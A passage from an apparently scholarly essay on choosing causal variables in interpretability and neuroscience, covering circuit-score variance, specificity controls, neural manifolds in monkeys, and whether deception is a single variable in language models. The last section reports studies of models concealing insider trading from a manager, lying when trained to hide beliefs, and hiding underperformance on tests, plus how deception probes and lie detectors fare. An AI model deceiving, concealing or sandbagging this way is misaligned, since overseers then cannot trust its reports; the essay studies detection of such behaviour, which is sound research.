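*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines the scores that researchers use to select the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Each score is an indirect effect, which researchers measure by patching in a component's activation from an altered version of the input. The score is exact for a fixed pair of original and altered inputs. To describe a behaviour in general, researchers average the score over many pairs and form a circuit from the components or connections with high averages.

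Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs, reworded prompts and varied the settings in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2, even the exact scores varied widely from input to input. Fast approximations added noise, and the selection step turned moderate differences in scores into very different circuits. For example, suppose a component has an effect of 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. In a sample of 100 inputs, its estimated average is usually within 0.1 of the true 0.5. But if the researcher keeps components that score above 0.5, this one enters the circuit in about half of the samples.

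Méloux and colleagues present such variance as a statistical symptom of non-identifiability, but the two problems need different remedies. The average effect in this example is identifiable, and more inputs would make the estimate as precise as anyone wanted. But the component has no single effect that holds for every input, however many are tested. In the three-bit example, the estimates have no noise, yet the ambiguity remains.

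### Two coordinate systems for one network

Defenders of these methods can reply that several sets of variables may each be real. A surveyor can locate a house by latitude and longitude or by a national grid. The numbers differ, but neither system is an artifact, because anyone can convert one into the other. On this view, two dictionaries may differ in their individual latents and still describe the same thing.

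Gerasimov and colleagues have the best evidence for this. Their unstable latents seldom returned individually, but the space they spanned together closely matched from run to run. To show how this can arise, they ran a simulation in which they gave an autoencoder 80 features with generic directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. The 80 returned on nearly every seed, but the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time because the plane allowed many choices of axes. They also cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that concepts with several dimensions allow more than one valid dictionary.

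The results from GPT-2 are less clear than those from the simulation. GPT-2's unstable latents spanned about 60% of the layer's effective dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large, so agreement on such a subspace is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

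If the explanation is right, it accounts for part of Paulo and Belrose's finding, but it also limits what researchers can claim. They could say that a certain subspace affects refusals, since other seeds would find the same subspace, but not that one latent in it is the cause, because another seed could divide the subspace into different latents.

The reply doesn't answer the results from random networks, because a change of coordinates has no bearing on whether a score is evidence of learning. The reply also fails when two explanations are incompatible. Both descriptions of the layer with three bits are accurate, and we can convert one into the other. But if the network then combines the bits in only one order, it can't be true both that it starts with the first two and that it starts with the last two. As with the two particles, the translation has to match interventions as well as values.

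### Controls that match everything except the variable

A variable can pass all these tests without having the effect that a researcher attributes to it. She still has to show that an edit works because of the variable she names, and not because almost any similar edit would. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed a standard for such evidence in September 2026. The researcher builds a second intervention in the same way, at the same place in the network, but removes the identity of the variable. Only the excess counts:

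$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here Δ is the measured effect, I_C is the intervention on the variable C, and I₀ is the matched control.

For a test case with a known cause, Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models, this made them choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they almost never mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation nevertheless used the identity of the suggested option.

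Each kind of evidence needs its own control. If copying an activation from the answering run changes the explanation run, the researcher also copies one from a run that suggested a different option, because an activation copied from any other run may have some effect. If a few components seem responsible for the effect, she compares them with components from the same layers that are equally important in general. If she finds a direction that predicts the suggested option, she scrambles the labels and fits another direction by the same procedure.

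The comparison with scrambled labels made the most difference. In one model, a direction predicted the suggested option with R² = 0.95, and editing along it had the largest effect in the study, clearly larger than for a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect with edits of similar size. This is probably because fitting even to meaningless labels finds directions along which these activations vary, and later layers respond more to those than to random directions. Eftekharizadeh does not count the remaining 24–39% as sufficient evidence.

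The same control would suit a latent that a researcher picks from a large dictionary because it predicts some label. She would repeat the search with shuffled labels, steer with the latent that best predicts them, and compare its effect with that of the original latent.

An experiment that fails such a control has not established the effect, but the network could still use the variable by a route that the experiment didn't test. Passing is necessary to establish the effect but not sufficient. A fourth model passed on one measure, but its edits differed in size from the control's. Changing the suggested option also changed whether the suggestion agreed with the model's answer, so the result could reflect that agreement instead of the option itself.

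## Latent factors in recordings of neural populations

Neuroscientists choose variables for networks of real neurons, with much less access than someone who has a language model's weights. Their electrodes sample only a small part of a brain area, and they usually don't know how the recorded cells connect. They often summarise the recordings by a few latent factors, quantities inferred from how the neurons' activity varies together. Like a latent in a sparse autoencoder, a factor can describe the activity well without causing anything.

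### From neurons to factors

The firing rates of n neurons at one moment form a point in n-dimensional space. Because the neurons' activity is correlated, the points recorded during a task tend to lie near a region with far fewer dimensions, called a neural manifold. In most of the work below, the manifold is a flat subspace.

Principal component analysis looks for this subspace by choosing perpendicular directions, each of which captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Factor analysis separates the variation that neurons share from the noise in each neuron. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used it to describe a list of spike counts u by ten factors z:

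$$z \sim N(0, I), \qquad u \mid z \sim N(\Lambda z + \mu,\ \Psi)$$

The matrix Λ contains the change in each neuron's activity per unit of each factor, μ contains each neuron's average activity, and Ψ contains the noise variances. The manifold is the set of activity patterns that combinations of the columns of Λ can produce. Rotating z and Λ together leaves the distribution of activity unchanged, so the data can identify the manifold but not the individual factors. Dynamical models add a rule for how the factors change over time, such as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ plus inputs.

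A low-dimensional manifold may reflect how the neurons are connected. It may also reflect the experiment. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that most experimental tasks are themselves low-dimensional. A monkey that only reaches for a few targets on a screen has little need for more varied neural activity.

### A large component with no effect

Principal component analysis ranks components by variance, so, like an autoencoder trained on reconstruction, it can favour quantities that don't affect the output. Suppose two neurons pull an arm in opposite directions, so the force is r₁ − r₂. Both fire faster when the animal is alert:

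$$r_1 = 30 + a + d, \qquad r_2 = 30 + a - d$$

Alertness, a, has a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second. The direction signal, d, is independent of it and has a standard deviation of 2.

| Component | What it tracks | Share of variance | Effect on the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | Alertness | 96% | None |
| r₁ − r₂ | Direction | 4% | All of it |

Raising both rates by 20 doesn't change the force, but raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 2 changes it by 4, a typical difference between reaches.

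Something similar may happen when an animal prepares to move. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* cites evidence that activity during preparation and activity during movement lie in perpendicular subspaces. This could let the motor cortex plan a reach without starting it.

### Learning with a brain–computer interface

A brain–computer interface turns recorded neural activity into movement, such as that of a cursor. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains, the recorded neurons are its only input and the researchers define the mapping completely, so they know how every pattern of activity will move the cursor.

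Sadtler and colleagues trained two monkeys to move a cursor to one of eight targets using 85–91 units in the motor cortex, where a unit is the activity picked up by one electrode. Each day they estimated the ten-dimensional manifold and set up an intuitive mapping, which converted the units' activity into ten factors and the factors into cursor velocity. They then changed the mapping in one of two ways:

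- For a within-manifold change, they shuffled the factors before the second step. The monkey could succeed with its usual patterns of activity by using them for different directions.
- For an outside-manifold change, they shuffled units before the first step. The monkey now needed combinations of activity that these units did not normally produce.

One monkey had 600 trials with each new mapping and the other had 400. The monkeys largely regained control of the cursor over 42 within-manifold sessions, but their performance stayed poor over 54 outside-manifold sessions. The difference was clear in each animal (P < 10⁻⁶ and P < 10⁻³). When the intuitive mapping returned, performance dropped briefly after the within-manifold sessions but not after the others, as we would expect if the monkeys had adapted only to the within-manifold changes.

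Sadtler and colleagues checked that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first, that they rotated the mapping by similar angles, and that they required similar changes in individual units. They conclude that low-dimensional projections can reveal "causal constraints on the activity attainable by networks of neurons".

This is good evidence that the manifold limits what a monkey can learn within hours, but not that the factors move the arm, because the decoder determined how each pattern affected the cursor. The researchers intervened on that mapping, while the monkeys' neural activity changed through its usual causes. The limit may also be temporary, since Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice could expand or rotate the manifold. Their best estimate of its dimension ranged from 4 to 16 across days, and they make no claim about the motor cortex's true dimension,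 partly because it probably depends on what the animal is doing.

### Pushing activity along the manifold

A more direct test is to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation* (2025; preprint 2022), O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues made excitatory neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys sensitive to light. They then delivered 200-millisecond light pulses while the monkeys performed a reaching task.

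The light moved the population's activity further than the greatest distance between any two states on normal trials. It moved activity strongly along the leading principal components, and more of the change than expected by chance lay in the 16–18 dimensions with most of the task's variance. Yet the monkeys' reaches did not change, and the activity returned to normal soon after the light went off. The only behavioural effect was a modest delay in starting the reach when the light came on in the premotor cortex at the same time as the monkey was given the go signal.

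The explanation resembles the two-neuron example. Excitatory cells raise the activity of the cells they connect to, and inhibitory cells lower it. A sketch with one group of each kind, where the columns give the effects of the excitatory and inhibitory groups, is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5 \\ 5 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A push of (1, 0) to the excitatory group becomes (5, 5) at the next step, because that group excites both. One step later, the activity is (0, 0), because excitation and inhibition cancel. The connections amplify the pattern in which both groups rise together, so that pattern accounts for a lot of variance, but it has little influence on later activity.

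O’Shea and colleagues therefore distinguish the task activity space, where variance is high, from the task dynamics space, which governs how task-related activity develops. They built a model of 1,500–2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units and required the second space to be self-contained. If ν is the activity of all the units and x = Jᵀν contains the factors, this means that

$$J^{\top} W = A J^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_{t+1} = A x_t + \text{inputs}$$

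The factors' future values then depend only on their current values and the inputs. The model has one factor for every 100 units, so the part of a random perturbation that lies in the task dynamics space is about √(1/100), or a tenth, of the perturbation's full length.

The model reproduced the large push and rapid recovery even though its connections were fitted without any stimulation trials. Matching its units to the recorded neurons did require some stimulation data. The responses to stimulation at each time were predicted using data from the other stimulation times.

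The light experiment leaves open whether changing the factors would change the reach. O’Shea and colleagues therefore stimulated two other monkeys with electric current. In some sessions the current visibly deflected the hand, mainly when applied to the primary motor cortex. The more the current distorted the estimated task factors, the more it affected behaviour. O’Shea and colleagues conclude that stimulation alters a reach only to the extent that it changes activity in the task dynamics space.

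The correlation supports this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the researchers did not choose which factors to change. Electric current also excites axons, the fibres that carry signals to other cells, so it could affect the arm without acting through the factors. The effect of stimulation can also depend on the task. In *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation*, Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025) found that electrical stimulation delayed monkeys' reaches to a stationary target but not to a moving one.

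Others dispute how self-contained the motor cortex is. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates, and attributed the changes of state during a reach to inputs from outside the motor cortex. If they are right, a model with only motor cortical factors omits important causes. Their evidence also comes from models, so it isn't conclusive.

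Activity outside the factors that researchers usually study may also matter. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, a 2025 preprint, describes a network model fitted to recordings from the motor cortex and thalamus of mice making a delayed choice. Changing the model's activity along the dimension that best encoded the coming choice had little effect on its decision, but changing activity along other dimensions reliably altered it. Nobody has shown that the same changes would alter a mouse's choice, since these interventions were made only on the fitted model.

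### Latent circuits

Most methods for finding factors don't explain how the connections between neurons produce them. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, make the factors nodes in a small circuit that has to do the task itself:

$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot{x} = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}x + w_{\text{in}}u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}x$$

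Here y is the activity of all the neurons, x the activity of the nodes, u the task's inputs and z the behaviour. The function f replaces negative values with zero, ẋ is the rate of change of x, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one. If the circuit fits exactly, then under some further assumptions its connections are related to those of the full network, W, by

$$Q^{\top} W Q = w_{\text{rec}}$$

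Strengthening a connection from node j to node i therefore corresponds to adding a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to the full network's connections, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q. Anyone with access to those connections can carry out this intervention.

Langdon and Engel tested their method on artificial networks of 50 units. Each network received input representing coloured, moving dots and had to choose left or right by their colour or motion, depending on an earlier cue. An eight-node circuit explained 96% of the variance in one network's activity. In this circuit, the cue for motion inhibited the colour nodes, and the cue for colour inhibited the motion nodes. The circuit was fitted without using the full network's connections. When Langdon and Engel translated those connections into the circuit's axes, they closely matched the circuit's connections (r = 0.89). Weakening the inhibition of colour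 in the full network made it respond to colour when it should have used only motion, as the circuit predicted.

They also compared the circuit's motion axis with the axis of a linear decoder trained to read the motion. The decoder worked equally well whether or not the motion was relevant. But pushing activity along the decoder's axis hardly affected the network's choices, while an equally large push along the circuit's axis shifted them. Linear probes can likewise find an axis from which a variable can be read but which has little effect on the network's output.

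The evidence from real brains is weaker. Langdon and Engel fitted circuits to recordings of 727 and 574 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys doing the same task. The circuits again inhibited the irrelevant information, but their subspaces accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variance. When they removed the connections between nodes from the model, they found a different subspace with much less suppression, in line with earlier studies. The factors therefore depended partly on the model's assumptions.

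Langdon and Engel could not set these factors in the monkeys, so they compared correct trials with error trials. The irrelevant information was suppressed less on error trials, as their account predicts, but this is still a correlation. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, also fitted models to monkeys' prefrontal activity and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. One used connections that changed with the context, while the other relied on subtler effects of context.

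Langdon and Engel's condition on the subspace also differs from O'Shea and colleagues'. Under their equations, activity that starts in the subspace must stay there, but activity from outside can flow in. A circuit could therefore describe normal trials correctly and still mispredict what happens after a perturbation in a direction outside the subspace.

### Real variables, summaries or products of the method

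Some neuroscientists regard the manifold as a real property of the brain. Steven Chase, one of Sadtler's co-authors, calls it "something really intrinsic to the brain" in Nautilus' *Brains cling to old habits when learning new tricks*. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that its patterns may be closer than single neurons to the basic units of voluntary control. Langdon and Engel's work fits a more modest view, that the factors summarise structure in the connections. A third view is that the factors are largely products of the task and the analysis.

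These views can each be right about different things. Sadtler and colleagues' results are hard to explain if the manifold is only a product of the analysis, because the manifold predicted what the monkeys could learn later that day. But the results don't support any particular set of axes within the manifold, and a new task might reveal more dimensions.

Perpendicular factors meet the distinctness criterion of independent fixability when there are fewer factors than neurons, since every combination of their values corresponds to some pattern of activity. This holds even if a monkey fails to produce some of those patterns, because the criterion doesn't require the combinations to be causally possible. A model that contains both the factors and all the neurons would violate the criterion, as does a model that contains both total cholesterol and its components.

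An intervention on a factor, like one on a probe's reading, is well-defined only if its effect doesn't also depend on the rest of the activity. For given inputs, this holds if the factors are self-contained and behaviour depends only on them. For this reason, O'Shea and colleagues' task dynamics space is a good candidate, unlike the leading principal components.

Setting a factor is difficult in practice because stimulation acts on cells rather than directly on the factor. To change one factor while holding the others fixed, researchers would have to raise some neurons' activity and lower that of others by exact amounts, including neurons that nobody recorded. Light that excites one type of cell can't do this, and electric current is even less selective. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* proposes using a fitted network to choose a few dozen neurons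 whose stimulation should most affect behaviour. So far, this method has changed the movements of a simulated mouse. Even in a real animal, it would show the effect of stimulating those cells, and the researcher would still need to check what else had changed.

### Brain regions and cognitive traits

The same problem arises with much coarser measurements. Brain imaging studies often group thousands of tiny regions into larger ones, and Spirtes asks whether this mixes regions with different functions. If a scanner measured only the average of the two neurons in the earlier example, it would record alertness and miss the direction signal. Setting the average to 40 would also be ambiguous, because rates of 40 and 40 give no force, but rates of 50 and 30 give a force of 20.

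Woodward raises the question for psychological traits. Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one variable or several, and it isn't obvious that it makes sense to look for genetic causes of a general tendency to take risks. Someone who gambles may never climb a mountain, and the two habits may have different causes.

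## Whether deception is a well-defined variable in a network

Deception, like a general tendency to take risks, may be one variable or several. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses "strategic deception" to mean systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A common definition of a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Applying either definition to a language model assumes that the model has something like beliefs, and applying the first also assumes that it has an aim.

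*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) discusses a broader definition from Park and colleagues. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals. This definition is useful for listing risks, but it covers both flattery by a chatbot and bluffing by an old poker program, and we have no reason to expect these to share an internal cause.

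Shkolnikov imagines a device in which one coin toss determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it discloses doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades without disclosing it. This looks deceptive, but the device's report doesn't depend on whether it traded or on what anyone will believe.

The behaviours that researchers study under this heading differ in similar ways:

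| Behaviour | Does the model assert something it takes to be false? | Does it aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | No | No |
| Role-play with a willing audience | Only in the story | No |
| Lie | Yes | Usually |
| Misleading omission | No | Yes |
| Hidden underperformance on a test | Often | Yes |

### When a model counts as believing something

Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. We can work out what an animal believes from what it does if we know what it wants, and we can usually guess that it wants food or safety. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In ordinary conversation, a model acts only by making statements, so we have no other behaviour to compare them with. Some philosophers also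 require an internal state that represents the belief.

Some models meet the behavioural standard reasonably well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, because inferred beliefs help to predict their outputs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) also found consistent beliefs in models' answers to questions, but warned that this consistency might not extend to other contexts.

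Asking a model afterwards what it believed can mislead. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same activations, so neither model could have secretly chosen different options in different runs. Yet when asked later, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

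A better test uses tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models, for example, to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. One such model used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On new tasks of this kind, models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time when built from one base model and 78% when built from another. A belief need not affect every such task, so we shouldn't expect 100%. But Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that they can expose in some other way.

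### Truth directions

Much early work looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained accurate probes for this, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the training statements contained no negations. They recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that the probes failed on sentences with "not", even after some training on other negated sentences. They argue that a representation of belief should be roughly consistent as well as accurate, so that a model doesn't count as believing both a claim and its negation.

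Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Copying the activations at the end of the statement moved the model's output towards "TRUE", which suggests that these activations carry information about the whole claim.

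The directions that separated true from false statements often but not always agreed across topics. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. At one layer of the smaller model, the direction for statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for their negations.

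Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as close association, could explain this. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences, where association goes with truth, may learn a mixture of the two. Bürger and colleagues (2024) later developed a truth probe that accounts for whether a sentence is negated.

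A truth direction may represent what the model takes to be true, which isn't always what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) supports this interpretation, because probes trained on true and false statements predicted whether a model would retract its own answers. Such a direction could separate lies from mistakes, since a mistaken model takes its answer to be true, but it would not separate lies from fiction.

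### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the intention to deceive instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers supply the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learns to distinguish which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe may get only "The blue whale is the" and can't rely on whether the full sentence is true.

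The probe generalised well to tests that included concealed insider trading and hidden underperformance, with an AUC above 0.96. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive reply a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

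These are results about detection. A high score would be useful for monitoring even if the probe responded to something that merely accompanies deception.

### Separating deception from role-play, reflex and error

To test a deception probe, researchers need replies they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are largely missing. One item in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a secure site has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to mislead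 anyone outside the story.

A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. If the prompt changed its belief about itself, that claim was false but sincere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labels that count a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. This rule excludes wrong answers that come from ignorance, but not those that come from role-play or a changed belief.

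Some deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, its whining is more likely to be a reflex. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

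Sampling creates a different kind of false reply. After a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, a separate step picks one. Shkolnikov showed models a factual record and asked about it. When the sampling rule left the false answer possible, about one reply in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. The activations before the choice are the same whichever answer is picked, so no variable in them can distinguish the false reply from the true one.

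Existing probes don't make these distinctions reliably. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe often flagged fiction. In one test, the model was prompted to speak for Boeing and protect its reputation, but it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

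Deception and role-play can still be distinct variables in principle. A swindler plays a role in order to deceive, an actor plays one without deceiving, and someone who isn't playing a role may or may not deceive. "Playing a role" and "aiming to mislead the listener" therefore have four possible combinations, as independent fixability requires, and a good dataset would include all four.

### What it would mean to set deception

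Even with perfect labels, it isn't clear what an intervention on deception would change. Let B be 1 if a model takes a claim to be true and 0 if it takes it to be false. Let A be 1 if it asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it, and let M be 1 if it aims to mislead. For outright assertions, we can write lying and deceptive lying as

$$L = |A - B|, \qquad D = M\,|A - B|$$

L, like the "mismatch" between two coins, can be changed in more than one way. Suppose a model believes a vault is secure and says so. We could make this a lie by changing its answer, so that the user hears the vault is not secure, or by changing its belief, so that the user still hears the vault is secure. Setting L to 1 is therefore an ambiguous manipulation for the user's belief. We can also turn D off by changing the answer, the belief or the aim, and this is ambiguous for the model's conduct on other topics, because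 only a change of aim is likely to affect it.

A later layer could still compute D and use it, but a network could also produce deceptive answers from A, B and M without computing D. A causal model should not include D alongside A, B and M, just as it should not include total cholesterol alongside its components.

An edit that changes deceptive answers may therefore change something other than deception. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and applied Bürger and colleagues' truth probe. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely their directions matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to them. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

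Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. Some of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the first group partly for its influence on the answer. On held-out statements, the gap was smaller, at 12% versus 8.5%.

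In a test with 800 statements, the edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the answers became no more accurate. The edit changed A, the model's answer, without making it match what the model took to be true. This shows that the edit can control behaviour, but not that the latents represent deception.

A researcher can test for an aim by varying whether deception would achieve anything. Shkolnikov used a scene in which a trading system acts on inside information and then reports to its manager, Amy. The models' preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy did not already know about it than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. We would expect this from a model that conceals in order to mislead, since hiding what Amy already knows would achieve nothing. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded.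 It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positive phrasing, and 8 points and 1 point with negative phrasing.

Two further tests fit that explanation less well. Telling the system that its objective was to maximise returns made concealment more likely, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. The other test compared prompts that gave an objective and a motive for concealment with prompts that also gave the tactic itself. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the objective and motive alone did not produce the same strategy.

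All these experiments change the prompt, so they show which facts about the situation matter but don't locate a variable inside the network. To show that one variable is responsible, a researcher would have to edit it and compare the effect with that of editing a control that doesn't represent the variable, such as the direction Eftekharizadeh fitted to scrambled labels.

### Stability across situations

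A single deception variable should work for different kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompts for honesty and dishonesty explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than subject matter. The result also means that what a probe measures depends heavily on how the researcher describes dishonesty.

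The standard probe had an AUC of 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.518 on hidden underperformance. On one part of MASK it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The best single replacement raised the average AUC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

That last figure is probably too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its results. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it was again the best 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also built a synthetic test for each of 16 kinds of deception. The probe trained for the kind being tested ranked in the top three in 8 of the 16 tests, compared with 3 expected by chance. Probes do seem to specialise, but more for some kinds of deception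 than others.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors also work on lies that a model has learned in training. On prompted lies, all four of their detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models. They then trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew its answer was false. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and honest replies, for three detectors:

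| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the examples were required to contain revealing reasoning.

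The drop in the table has more than one cause. The first probe's AUC on trained lies was 0.75, so it ranked replies better than chance, but its threshold was no longer right for them. The first and third detectors also did badly when the model was given the secret about gender by a prompt instead of by training, so they may be unable to detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so its drop on trained lies is more likely to come from the training.

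### One variable, several, or an observer's description

The best evidence for a single variable is that a probe trained on simple facts could detect concealed insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues also found that six of their specialised probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave highly correlated scores (0.84 to 0.97). Probes trained on harmless behaviour such as jokes formed a separate group, so the six weren't just detecting unusual prompts. Natarajan and colleagues think the probes partly capture a shared signal of deceptive intent. To confirm this, researchers could find a direction using outright lies, then test it unchanged on omission and hidden underperformance in models whose beliefs they have checked. Removing the direction should reduce all three behaviours more than a matched control does, without affecting fiction or honest mistakes.

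The gains from specialised probes are evidence that deception is several narrower variables, but they could also arise if the probes read the same variable with different amounts of interference from other features. Stronger evidence would be one edit that reduced concealment but not outright lying, and another that reduced outright lying but not concealment.

The narrower variables could also be components of deception rather than varieties of it: what the model takes to be true, what it asserts, what it takes the listener to know, and what its goal is. These seem better candidates, because each has a clearer meaning than "deception" and a model needs most of them for honest conversation too. Shkolnikov's result about Amy suggests a test. If a researcher could find where a network represents the listener's knowledge, changing only that representation should reduce concealment as much as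 changing the prompt does.

The third possibility is that deception exists only in an observer's description. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no variable for them, because each one comes from a new search through possible moves. By Dennett's standard, a model could likewise be deceptive without an internal variable for deception. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

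They note that when deception is complex, current models usually write out their intention to deceive in their reasoning. The shared cause of the deception may then be a passage of text, which a researcher can read and rewrite, even if the activations that lead to it differ from case to case.

The observer's view would gain support if beliefs and aims kept predicting a model's behaviour in new situations while experiments on its activations found a different cause each time. Failing to find a common variable would be weaker evidence, because each search covers only certain layers and kinds of variable.

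## Whether the right variables depend on the investigator's purposes

Deception could be a useful variable for someone who monitors a model, even if no edit to the model could set it. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour would need a variable that an edit could set. Few philosophers deny that purposes influence which variables researchers choose, but philosophers disagree about whether purposes also affect which causal claims are true, and whether two purposes can lead to contradictory claims.

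### Goals and objective answers

Woodward thinks that researchers choose their goal, but that once they adopt the goal of causal explanation and spell it out, the system they study determines which variables serve it. By a goal he means a broad aim, such as causal explanation or prediction. He excludes personal preferences, such as some psychologists' preference for variables that describe only behaviour.

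Woodward denies that this makes causal truth relative to anyone's interests. A researcher who chooses variables only for prediction isn't making causal claims. If others read her predictions as claims about interventions, many of those claims will be false. He also points out that describing causal relations as they really are is itself a possible goal, so having a goal doesn't conflict with accuracy.

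He accepts a milder kind of dependence. One neuroscientist may study how single ion channels open during a nerve impulse, while another studies the overall circuit that allows the neuron to produce the impulse. They need different variables, but their findings don't contradict each other.

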